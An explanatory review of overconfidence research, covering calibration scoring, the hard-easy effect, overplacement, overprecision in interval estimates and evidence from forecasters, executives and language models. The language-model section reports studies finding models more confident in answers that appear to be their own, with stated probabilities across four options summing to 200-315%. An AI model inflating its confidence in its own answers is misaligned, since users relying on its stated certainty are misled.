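# Overconfidence: how it is measured, why it arises, and what it means for AI forecasts

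## How overconfidence is measured, and its three varieties

People are overconfident when they are right less often than they expect to be. Psychologists began to measure overconfidence in the 1950s, and most of what they know about it comes from quizzes in which people say how confident they are in each answer. The term covers three different errors, which researchers long treated as one.

A typical quiz question is whether absinthe is (a) a liqueur or (b) a precious stone. The quiz taker picks an answer (the correct one is a liqueur) and then states the probability that their pick is right, from 50% to 100%. The scale starts at 50% because random guessing is right half the time on average, and anyone who thinks their answer is less likely than that to be right should switch to the other one.

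A stated probability is subjective, meaning that it expresses a degree of belief. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of probabilities*, the standard review of the early research, stress that the world contains no correct probability to compare it with. Absinthe, for example, either is a liqueur or isn't. If someone gives a statement a 70% probability and it turns out to be false, that doesn't refute the 70%, which allowed a 30% chance of being wrong. A single error would refute only a stated 100%. But if the same person gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, the probabilities are poorly calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between stated probability and frequency. Of the claims a well-calibrated person gives 80%, about 80% turn out to be true.

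The forecasts need to be independent. Ten forecasts that all depend on one election will be right or wrong together, so they test the forecaster little better than a single forecast would.

### Scoring a set of answers

Researchers usually show calibration with a calibration curve. They collect many answers, group them by stated confidence (60% to 69%, for example), and plot the share correct in each group against the group's average confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The curve falls below the diagonal where people were right less often than they expected.

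The simplest single-number measure of overconfidence is mean confidence minus the share of correct answers. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) computed it for people who each answered 500 two-choice questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants. Twelve untrained people had a mean confidence of 74.1% and got 68.4% right, for a score of +5.7 percentage points. Eight others, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, were psychologists in the field or their assistants and knew the research on overconfidence well. They had a mean confidence of 68.2% and got 75.0% right, for a score of −6.8. All eight were underconfident, apparently because they tried too hard to avoid overconfidence.

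Errors in opposite directions cancel in this score. Imagine someone who says 50% for half the questions and 90% for the other half, and gets 70% right in both halves. Their mean confidence and share correct are both 70%, so they score a perfect zero despite being underconfident on one half and overconfident on the other. Researchers therefore also use a calibration score, which is the squared gap between confidence and share correct at each level of confidence, averaged over all the answers. This person is off by 0.2 at both levels and scores 0.04, where zero is perfect. On this measure Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found little difference between their experts (0.0100) and the untrained (0.0118), since squaring removes the direction of the error. Fifteen people who had earlier practised with feedback on their calibration did better than both groups, at 0.0055.

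Good calibration is also compatible with knowing nothing. A person who tosses a coin for every answer and always says 50% will be almost perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a measure from meteorology, takes knowledge into account as well. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts, which Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, an earlier version of their review, set out for two-choice questions:

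Brier score = c(1 − c) + (1/N) Σ nₜ(rₜ − cₜ)² − (1/N) Σ nₜ(cₜ − c)²

Here N is the number of answers and c is the share of them that are correct. At each confidence level rₜ there are nₜ answers, of which a share cₜ is correct. The first term falls as people get more answers right, so long as they beat chance. The middle term is the calibration score. The last term, called resolution, lowers the total when people can tell the answers they know from the ones they don't. The imaginary person above scores 0.21 + 0.04 − 0 = 0.25, the same as the coin-tosser. If 50% of the first half and 90% of the second half had been right, the total would have been 0.21 + 0 − 0.04 = 0.17, with the same mean confidence and number of correct answers.

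### What the early experiments found

In one of the best-known studies of overconfidence, published by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp in 1965, people grew much more confident as they read more about a case but little more accurate. Plous (1993) describes the study in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and 6 undergraduates read about "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran, in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 five-option questions about Kidd's personality and behaviour and stated their confidence. Between the first instalment and the last, mean confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose from 26% to 28%. Random guessing would have given 20%.

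The contrast rests on one patient. If Kidd was unusual, all 32 judges would go wrong together, so their errors would not be independent. Oskamp's less famous 1962 study is less vulnerable to this problem because it used many patients. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe how 72 people, from undergraduates to experienced clinicians, looked at 200 personality-test profiles of men in a veterans' hospital and judged whether each man was a psychiatric or a medical patient. The groups were overconfident overall, but less so than the judges in the Kidd study. The undergraduates, for example, were right 70% of the time, with a mean confidence of 78%.

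Oskamp then trained the undergraduates in two ways, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in both groups. Half learned simple rules for reading the profiles, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%. The other half got feedback on their calibration, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%.

In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how often people are wrong when they feel certain. In some of their experiments people answered in odds, which have no upper limit and so let them express different degrees of near-certainty. Odds of 1,000 to 1 allow about one error in a thousand answers, but participants who gave those odds were right only 81% to 88% of the time. At a million to one they were right 90% to 96% of the time. They were also willing to bet money on their judgments. Poor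 intuition for enormous odds is probably part of the explanation, but the pattern also appears when people answer in percentages. The untrained group in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's later study claimed complete certainty for 22.4% of their answers and were right on 85% of those.

By the time of the 1982 review, there were enough such experiments to describe a typical result. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on the research project under which the review was written, gives a mean confidence of 80% with 65% of answers correct. Among answers given with complete certainty, about 80% are correct. As confidence rises from 50% to 100%, the share correct might rise from 50% to 80%, so people are right more often when they feel surer, but not by as much as they think. These figures come from questions of moderate to great difficulty. On easy questions, the gap between confidence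 and accuracy shrinks or reverses.

In the studies Perceptronics summarised, people were just as overconfident when researchers raised the stakes, clarified the instructions, explained at greater length what the probabilities meant, or warned them that they were likely to be overconfident. Intensive training with personal feedback did help.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Some people are well calibrated at their work. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction carry a number showing how sure the forecaster was. Cooke tried this on 1,951 predictions. The ones he marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for those he gave normal probability and 78.7% for those he marked "doubtful". Because he used labels rather than probabilities, these results can't show calibration in the strict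 sense, but they do show that Cooke could tell which predictions were more likely to come true.

The stronger evidence comes from the US Weather Bureau, which collected rain forecasts from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. Lichtenstein and colleagues plot a quarter of these data, and each curve is based on more than 16,800 forecasts. For the period immediately after the forecast, stated probability and actual frequency differed by 3 percentage points on average. For forecasts two periods further ahead, the average difference was still only 5 points.

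Forecasters did worse in 1951, when the probabilities that eight professionals in Salt Lake City attached to their rain forecasts were too high across most of the range. The reviewers suggest that they may have been hedging, since the public forgives a false warning of rain more readily than a missed one. Murphy attributed the better results of the late 1960s to the experience with probabilities that forecasters had gained since then, and to the later forecasts being real ones made on the job.

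Expert bridge players are the other standard exception. In bridge, the two sides bid for a contract, a promise to win a certain number of tricks, and the side that wins the bidding then tries to fulfill it. In a 1987 study, Gideon Keren asked players for the probability that the contract would succeed. Experts were close to perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

Both groups of professionals get regular feedback. The forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and the bridge player finds out within minutes whether the contract succeeded. Both do this thousands of times with the same kind of question. A clinician who judges a patient's character may never learn whether the judgment was right. According to Perceptronics, expertise in the subject is not enough, and people also seem to need training or procedures aimed at judgment.

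Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a perfectly consistent reasoner who learns how each event turned out before judging the next should always expect to be calibrated. Without such feedback, a reasoner who regards the events as interchangeable should expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. Most quiz-takers get no feedback between questions, so some miscalibration on a quiz need not be irrational. Kadane and Lichtenstein still thought the findings of widespread overconfidence were probably sound, but they doubted that training people to be calibrated was worth the effort.

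It is hard to say how far calibration learned on one kind of question carries over to another. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologists Adams and Adams gave eight people calibration feedback for four days on tasks such as judging the share of blue dots in a display and lifting weights blindfolded. On the fifth day, these people were better calibrated at classifying word pairs than eight others who had received no feedback. This suggests some transfer, but the experiment was very small, and it would be rash to assume that a well-calibrated bridge player is also well calibrated about the economy.

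### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

So far, overconfidence has meant any excess of confidence over accuracy. Moore and Healy argued in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that this definition combines three varieties that should be kept separate. A ten-question quiz can illustrate all three.

Overestimation is believing that one's performance, ability or chance of success is better than it is. A student who believes he got five questions right when he got three has overestimated his score.

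Overplacement occurs when people think they rank higher relative to others than they do. A student overplaces herself if she believes her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. She may know her own score exactly and be wrong only about her classmates' scores.

Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. Suppose 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, but 20 of them actually scored above five. The group was too sure, because at most about 10 should have been wrong. The 20 who were wrong had guessed too low, so they showed overprecision while underestimating their own performance.

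Moore and Healy searched a database of the psychological literature for "overconfidence" and found 365 publications, 72% of them empirical. About 64% of the empirical studies dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and 5% with overplacement. The last figure understates the amount of research on overplacement, because many researchers call it the "better-than-average" effect; a search for that phrase turned up another 146 articles.

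The absinthe question fits awkwardly into this scheme. Someone who says 95% when 70% is justified has overestimated the chance of having answered correctly, and has also put too much trust in a belief about absinthe. With only two options, these are the same error. To separate them, a researcher would need to find people who were too sure that they had done badly, as the 20 students were. That can't happen on a two-choice question, because a person who is nearly certain that "precious stone" is wrong is nearly certain that "liqueur" is right, and will choose it.

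Moore and Healy found that roughly 74% of studies of overestimation asked for confidence item by item. Those studies made up a little under half of all the empirical work they counted. Asking people to estimate their total score over a set of questions instead makes it easier to distinguish overestimation from excessive certainty, because someone can guess too low a total and still be too sure of it. Another method is to ask for a range around a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and see how often the range contains the true value.

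The data do not support the idea that the three varieties share a cause, although researchers had routinely assumed that they do and that evidence for one could therefore count as evidence for the others. People overestimate their performance most on hard tasks, but on those same tasks they tend to rank themselves too low compared with others. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, participants on average gave themselves a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, though the other student presumably knew no more than they did.

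Many researchers have blamed overconfidence for wars or failed businesses, but it matters which kind they mean. The founder of a failed restaurant may have overrated her own cooking, judged it correctly but underrated the restaurant across the street, or been much too sure of a reasonable guess about how many customers would come. Surveys in which most drivers rate themselves above the median are relevant to the second explanation but provide very little evidence about the third.

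## Why people look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones

How overconfident people appear depends a great deal on how hard the questions are. On two-choice quizzes where people get fewer than about 75% of the answers right, their mean confidence tends to exceed their accuracy. On easier quizzes, it tends to fall below their accuracy. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. As questions get harder, confidence drops more slowly than accuracy.

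Physicians' confidence also falls less than their accuracy when cases get harder. Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, asked 118 physicians to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians were right 55.3% of the time on the easier cases and 5.8% on the harder ones, but their mean confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If 7.2 means roughly 72%, they were overconfident even on the easier cases, so the study shows only the overconfidence half of the hard–easy effect. That overconfidence may still matter for patients, because the more confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests.

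Researchers will probably find overconfidence if they give people a hard quiz, and may find underconfidence if the quiz is easy. Psychologists have therefore argued for decades about how much of the effect is psychological and how much results from the choice of questions.

### The choice of questions

Almost everyone asked whether New York or Rome is farther north wrongly picks New York. A question about Berlin and Rome would be much easier, but is much less likely to appear in a quiz. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argue in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that quiz-writers' tendency to choose harder questions produces most of the overconfidence that psychologists have found.

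Their theory describes how someone might decide which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person who remembers both populations answers with complete certainty. Anyone else looks for a clue that separates the two cities, trying the most reliable clue first. One clue is whether a city has a team in the Bundesliga, the top football league. When only one of two West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants had a team in 1988/89, that city was larger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience will pick that city and feel about 91% sure. If the clue doesn't separate the cities, the person tries another, such as whether one of them is a state capital. If no clue works, they guess and say they are 50% sure.

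Confidence based on the usual clues should match accuracy across German cities in general, but it will be too high on a quiz whose author has picked pairs of cities for which those clues fail.

To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and wrote a question about each of the 300 possible pairs. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered these, along with 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. On the general-knowledge questions, mean confidence was 66.7% and accuracy was 52.9%, a typical amount of overconfidence. On the city questions, mean confidence was 70.8% and accuracy was 71.7%, so the overconfidence disappeared. A second experiment with 97 new students gave a similar result.

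After each block of 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. For the ordinary questions they guessed about 25, which was about one too low, but their confidence in the individual answers implied about 33. If both figures are degrees of belief, the students contradicted themselves, because the expected number of right answers is the sum of the separate probabilities. Gigerenzer and colleagues deny that this is a contradiction. They compare the students to a wine taster whose host likes to bring out odd bottles. The taster judges each wine by its taste, but estimates their own score from how they have done with this host before. This plausibly explains how the two numbers arise, but a taster who remembers the host's habits also has good reason to be less sure about each bottle.

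The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the city questions were also much easier, so the hard–easy effect alone could explain the difference. When they asked people which of two US states had the higher voting rate, people were right only about half the time and were overconfident, even though the pairs were chosen at random. Gigerenzer and colleagues had checked a different explanation, that the subject matter of the city questions made the difference. They picked 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge ones in difficulty, and people were overconfident on those too, so the subject matter doesn't seem to be responsible. But this result can't show whether selection or difficulty is responsible. Both theories predict it, because picking questions that people got wrong selects questions that are misleading as well as hard.

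Hoffrage later designed an experiment to separate the two explanations, described in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011). It required two random sets of questions that differed in difficulty, but it failed because German participants did practically as well on American cities, many of which they had never heard of, as on German ones. This unexpected result led to a new theory, that people pick the city whose name they recognise.

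Better evidence came from pooling many studies. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) compared 95 sets of questions that researchers had selected in the usual way with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries of the world. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the random ones. When they compared only hard sets, with 65% of answers correct in both groups, overconfidence was 10 points for the selected questions and 5 for the random ones. Selection therefore seems to account for about half of the overconfidence on hard questions. Nearly half of the random sets came from their own laboratory, where researchers had long argued for this explanation, but the pattern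 fits the theory well and no rival theory predicted it.

### Random error

Random error can make the same person look overconfident and underconfident at once. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) examined a conflict between two lines of research. Some researchers started with events whose probability they knew and looked at the probabilities people stated for them. The stated probabilities were not extreme enough, which suggests underconfidence. Others, as in most calibration studies, started with the answers to which people gave a certain probability, counted how many were right, and found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues showed that the same data can yield both findings.

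Imagine someone who gives 300 answers. The true chance of being right is 60% for 100 of them, 75% for another 100, and 90% for the last 100. The person senses these chances correctly but reports them unreliably, stating the correct figure 60% of the time and each of the two wrong figures 20% of the time.

| True chance of being right | Reports of 60% | Reports of 75% | Reports of 90% | Mean report |
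|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 20 | 20 | 69% |
| 75% | 20 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 90% | 20 | 20 | 60 | 81% |
| Share of these answers that are right | 69% | 75% | 81% | |

The person says 90% a hundred times. Sixty of those answers have a 90% chance of being right, but 20 have only a 75% chance and 20 only a 60% chance, so about 54 + 15 + 12 = 81 turn out to be right. Someone who sorts the answers by stated confidence will conclude that the person is overconfident when they say 90%. Someone who sorts all the person's answers by true chance will conclude that the person is underconfident on the easiest ones, which have a 90% chance of being right but an average stated confidence of only 81%. The hardest answers have a 60% chance of being right but an average stated confidence of 69%. This pattern is the hard–easy effect, and it appears here even though the person has no tendency to overrate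 themselves.

Across all 300 answers, though, mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%. Noise of this kind moves reports toward the middle, and on a balanced quiz the errors cancel. It can produce overall overconfidence only when most of the questions are hard. It also doesn't explain why selected questions produce more overconfidence than random ones of the same difficulty. Whatever its cause, the miscalibration misleads anyone who relies on the person's reports. If a doctor is 90% sure of a diagnosis but right only 81% of the time, the patient's risk of a wrong diagnosis is nearly twice what the doctor's confidence implies.

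Chance also distorts the measurement. Suppose a quiz contains a few more misleading questions than usual. Accuracy falls, and if confidence stays the same, the overconfidence score rises by the same amount, because it is confidence minus accuracy. The unlucky choice of questions makes the quiz look harder and people look more overconfident. The ends of the scale also limit the possible scores. Someone who gets every answer right can't be overconfident, and someone who gets only half of them right can't be underconfident if the scale starts at 50%.

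Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 random question sets from their own laboratory. To deal with the unlucky draws, they used half of the data to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. Before the corrections, each 10-point drop in accuracy went with about 6 more points of overconfidence. Afterwards it went with 2, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the true hard–easy effect on such quizzes is much smaller than it appears in the raw data, though it could still be nearly 5 points. Juslin and colleagues also warn that errors may accumulate when corrections are combined.

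### Better than average, and worse

When people compare themselves with others, difficulty has the opposite effect, and they tend to overrate themselves at easy tasks and underrate themselves at hard ones. In a 1981 survey by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 93% of the American students and 69% of the Swedish ones rated themselves more skilful drivers than the median driver in their group. This is a classic example of the better-than-average effect. The psychologist Justin Kruger found in 1999 that people tend to rate themselves below average at difficult skills such as juggling, which vanity doesn't explain.

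Moore and Healy explain both findings and the hard–easy effect with a single model. Its main assumption is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. When people have poor information, a sensible estimate stays closer to what they expected beforehand.

In the model, a student's score on a ten-question quiz is the average score on that quiz plus the student's difference from that average. After the quiz, the student has a feeling about their score, which equals the true score plus a random error. Suppose that before the quiz, the student expected everyone to score 5. Let the variance be 4 for the quiz average, 2 for differences between people and 2 for the error in the feeling. The variance of the feeling is then 4 + 2 + 2 = 8.

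Now suppose that the quiz felt like a 9, which is 4 points above expectation. The student has to decide how much of that surprise to believe. Of the variance of 8, the quiz and the student's own performance contribute 6, and both of these affect the student's true score. So the student should believe 6/8 of the surprise:

Own score = 5 + (6/8) × (9 − 5) = 8

Only the quiz average, with a variance of 4, affects other people's scores as well. For them the student should believe 4/8 of the surprise:

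Others' scores = 5 + (4/8) × (9 − 5) = 7

If everyone in the class scored 9, they would on average guess 8 for themselves and 7 for everyone else. They would underestimate their own scores but still think they had beaten their classmates. If the quiz was so hard that everyone scored 1, the same formulas give average guesses of 2 for themselves and 3 for everyone else. They would then overestimate their own scores but think they had done worse than their classmates.

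The formula for one's own score in Moore and Healy's paper appears to contain an error. It weights the prior expectation by the variance for people plus the variance for error, divided by the total. In this example that is 4/8, which is the right weight for estimating the quiz average, but the weight for one's own score should be the error variance divided by the total, or 2/8. With the printed weight, the student would guess 7 for everyone, including themselves, and the better-than-average effect would disappear. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's verbal argument, which requires only that people adjust their estimates of others less than their estimates of themselves.

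The model works even if people are imperfect statisticians, as long as their estimates fall between what they expected and what they experienced. Moore and Healy also apply it to risk. People overestimate the chance that a rare event will happen to them, and overestimate it even more for others, just as they do with scores on a hard quiz. For example, smokers overestimate their own chance of getting lung cancer but think other smokers are in more danger.

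To test the model, Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes each, on subjects such as geography, film and sport. Six quizzes were easy, six medium and six hard, and the students didn't know which kind was coming. They earned money for doing well and for predicting scores accurately. Before each quiz, they expected an average score of 5.36 out of ten, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. After taking it, but before learning the answers, they estimated both scores again. Overplacement in the results below is how far they thought they had beaten the other person, minus how far they actually had.

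| Quizzes | Actual score | Believed score | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

These results fit the model. Prior expectations also influenced the students' estimates of others more than their estimates of themselves, as the model requires. The errors did not decline steadily over the 18 rounds, although the students saw the true scores after each one. That makes sense if the errors come from missing information about each new quiz, because feedback on the last quiz can't supply it.

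The result for the hard quizzes is weaker evidence than it seems. The average score was 0.71 and the minimum was zero, so students had far more room to guess too high than too low, and almost any random error would produce overestimation. The comparative half of the pattern also doesn't always appear. *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance* reports five experiments that again found overestimation on hard tasks and underestimation on easy ones, but no overconfidence in how people placed themselves relative to others.

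The model also does not explain overprecision. The students were too sure of their score estimates at every level of difficulty, including the medium quizzes, where their estimates were right on average.

### When overconfidence pays

Some researchers think people are overconfident because overconfidence benefits them. Johnson and Fowler, in *The evolution of overconfidence* (2011), model two contestants who each claim a prize if they believe they are the stronger. A lone claimant gets the prize without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, both lose something by fighting, and the stronger one wins the prize. Overconfidence spreads in this model when contestants are unsure of each other's strength and the prize is large enough compared with the loss from fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each contestant loses 2 by fighting. A contestant with a 30% chance of winning the fight gains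 1 on average by claiming, but under the model's rule will claim only if they overrate themselves. A contestant who weighed the odds against the stakes could make the same choice with accurate beliefs. In an experimental war game, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues found that players were overconfident about how well they would do and that the more overconfident players were more likely to attack (*Overconfidence in wargames*, 2006). This supports a link between overconfidence and aggression, but it doesn't show that attacking was a good idea. An advantage for the overconfident might explain a general tilt toward overconfidence, but it can't explain why people rate themselves below average at juggling.

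### Language models

The hard–easy effect also appears in AI language models, which presumably have no self-image to protect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Mean confidence was 88% and mean accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, and nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

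One of the six sets avoids several of the problems in the human studies. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and a minimum age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables, so a lucky or unlucky draw of questions cannot distort the accuracy score. The questions also are not tricky, since a narrower range is plainly harder to hit. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%.

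Much of this came from the simpler chat models, whose mean confidence on the life-expectancy questions was 66.5%, against an actual probability of 52.8%. The five models trained to reason at length before answering were almost perfectly calibrated on average, with a mean confidence of 53.5% against an actual probability of 54.2%, and their confidence followed difficulty much more closely. Michael and colleagues attribute the hard–easy effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, as Erev and colleagues did for people. The models may also be imitating the human writing they learned from. The chat models, for example, gave multiples of 5% in 91% of their answers. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, with OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 among the newest, so the figures may not hold for later models.

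Noise can't explain why a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions with an answer to each, placing the same answer in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's. They then asked the models how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. They tested all four options for each question, so the models were often rating answers they would not have chosen. When the options appeared to be the model's own, its confidence in all four, only one of which could be correct, added up to between about 200% and 315%.

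The six models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, also date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, showed the same bias when tested, at 8 to 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that, when asking a model how sure it is, users present its answer as if they had written it themselves. In their tests, this made the models less overconfident without retraining.

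## Why stated ranges are too narrow, and what widens them

When people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer, only about half of the ranges do. The share of ranges that contain the true value is called coverage, and coverage well below the stated confidence is the usual evidence of overprecision. *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982) was among the first papers to document this, using questions such as how many eggs a country produces in a year.

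Overestimation reverses on easy tasks and overplacement reverses on hard ones, but overprecision in ranges seldom reverses, partly because of arithmetic. The coverage of 90% ranges can fall short of 90% by up to 90 percentage points but can exceed it by only 10. Errors in width also don't cancel out. Suppose the correct 90% range for a quantity is 100 units wide, and a person's ranges are 50 units wide half the time and 150 the other half. The average width is correct, but if the quantity is normally distributed (a bell curve), the narrow ranges contain it 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, so overall coverage is only 79%. Centring a range too high or too low also lowers coverage.

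This can't be the whole explanation, because people's ranges are also too narrow on average. How narrow they are depends heavily on how researchers ask for them.

### The wording of the question

In 2004 the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared two ways of asking for an 80% range. Some people gave a single range. Others gave two separate figures, one they were 90% sure was too low and one they were 90% sure was too high. The single ranges contained the true answer 39% of the time, and the ranges made from two figures contained it 57% of the time. Soll and Klayman thought that giving two figures leads people to draw on more evidence, according to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020).

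Asking people to judge a ready-made range helps even more. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people stated the probability that a given range contained the answer, instead of producing a range for a given probability. Both questions concern the same belief, so a consistent person would give matching answers.

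Overprecision may come mostly from asking people for a range, which is an unnatural question. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the width of American football fans' 90% ranges for a team's score and their willingness to bet on their predictions.

But people also act too sure. *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which Albert Mannes and Don Moore had participants guess the high temperature on randomly chosen days and paid them in lottery tickets for accuracy. In some rounds, participants could still earn tickets if they guessed too high, but not if they guessed too low. It then made sense to guess high, by a margin that depended on how wrong the guess might be. Participants shifted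 their guesses in the right direction, but by less than their actual errors warranted.

### A few remembered cases

*The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) explains both the narrow ranges and the effect of the wording with a naive sampling model. In this model, people recall a few cases and describe them accurately, but assume that all other cases are spread out in the same way.

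Imagine someone who wants a range for tomorrow's drive to work and recalls four earlier drives, which took 22, 25, 31 and 38 minutes. They say 22 to 38 minutes. If all five drives are random draws from the same distribution, tomorrow's is equally likely to have any rank among the five, from shortest to longest. It falls outside the range only if it is the shortest or the longest, which has a chance of 2 in 5. The range therefore has a 60% chance of containing it. For n remembered cases the formula is:

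Chance that the range contains the next case = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

Reaching 90% takes 19 cases, which is more than most people can keep in mind at once.

The driver can make better use of the same four memories when judging a range that someone else has chosen. Asked how likely the drive is to take 20 to 35 minutes, the driver recalls that three of the four drives fell in that range and says 75%. An answer based on only four drives may be far off, but such answers will be right on average because nobody fitted the range to the remembered drives.

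Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) later found support for the model in four experiments on single-number guesses. Participants sometimes guessed values that they knew, when asked, to be the least likely. This makes sense if people base a guess on a few cases that happen to come to mind, but it would be odd if they consulted everything they knew.

### Ignorance that people notice but don't use

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, found that people recognize their own ignorance but make poor use of that awareness. Alpert and Raiffa had urged their participants to widen their ranges and admit what they didn't know, and many later researchers have also assumed that people are overprecise because they don't appreciate their own ignorance.

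In their third experiment, 960 people answered questions such as how long workers in Atlanta take to commute, with commuting times divided into five categories. Half picked the category they thought was most common and gave the chance that a randomly chosen worker fell into it. The other half estimated the percentage of workers in the most common category, whichever one that was.

The chance should be lower than the percentage, because the person may have picked the wrong category. Suppose someone thinks that the most common category contains 40% of workers and the runner-up 20%, and that their pick is equally likely to be either one. The chance for their pick is then (0.5 × 40%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 30%.

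| Question | Average answer | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage in the most common category | 42% | 41% |
| Chance of falling in the category picked | 41% | 28% |

People had a good idea of how concentrated the categories were, but on average they made almost no allowance for having picked the wrong category.

Some participants also rated their confidence that they could identify the most common category. Those who were not at all confident gave well-calibrated chances, which were 14 points lower than the percentages they stated. Those who were extremely confident gave chances 15 points higher than their percentages. Confidence cannot justify this excess, because even perfect knowledge would only make the two figures equal. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average their uncertainty about the world and their uncertainty about their own knowledge, when they should add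 the two.

An earlier experiment by the same team supports the same conclusion. Some participants learned the median of each distribution they were estimating, such as the median household income in Cleveland. This made their estimates more accurate, but people who didn't know the median spread their probabilities no more widely than those who did. Overconfidence averaged about 11 points without the median and 8 with it.

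These results don't rule out naive sampling. Soll's participants judged categories they were given, the format in which the model predicts less overconfidence. Both explanations may be right. People may base the width of a range on a few memories, then fail to widen it for what they might have forgotten or never known.

People may also state narrow ranges out of politeness. Soll and colleagues cite research by Yaniv and Foster suggesting that people avoid very wide ranges because such ranges don't help the listener. For example, an estimate that a journey will take between three hours and five days is probably right but not very useful.

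### Finance chiefs and economists

Experts centre their ranges more accurately, but their ranges do not necessarily contain the true value more often. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California San Diego about both the industry and the university. The experts on each subject gave ranges that were better centred but also narrower, and the two effects on coverage cancelled out.

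The largest body of evidence on experts comes from a quarterly survey of American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. It asks for a low and a high estimate of the S&P 500 share index's return over the next year. The actual return should have a 1-in-10 chance of falling below the low estimate and a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding the high one, so the two form an 80% range. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed 13,346 of these forecasts from 2001 to 2011 and found that the actual return fell within the range 36.3% of the time.

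Everyone surveyed in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so the forecasts test only 40 one-year returns, whose periods overlap. In the first quarter of 2008, just before the market crashed, the return fell outside the ranges of all 280 executives. But bad luck can't explain how narrow the ranges were. They averaged 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Coverage was only 59% even in the least volatile quarters, when executives might have had good reason to expect a calm year.

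*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added surveys up to 2017, in which coverage was even lower, at 24.0%. The executives weren't too optimistic or pessimistic, since the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%. They learned slowly from their mistakes, widening their next range by about 15%, or 2 percentage points, after a miss. The first miss had more effect than later ones, and by the ninth they no longer widened their ranges. The executives who were initially worst calibrated adjusted the least.

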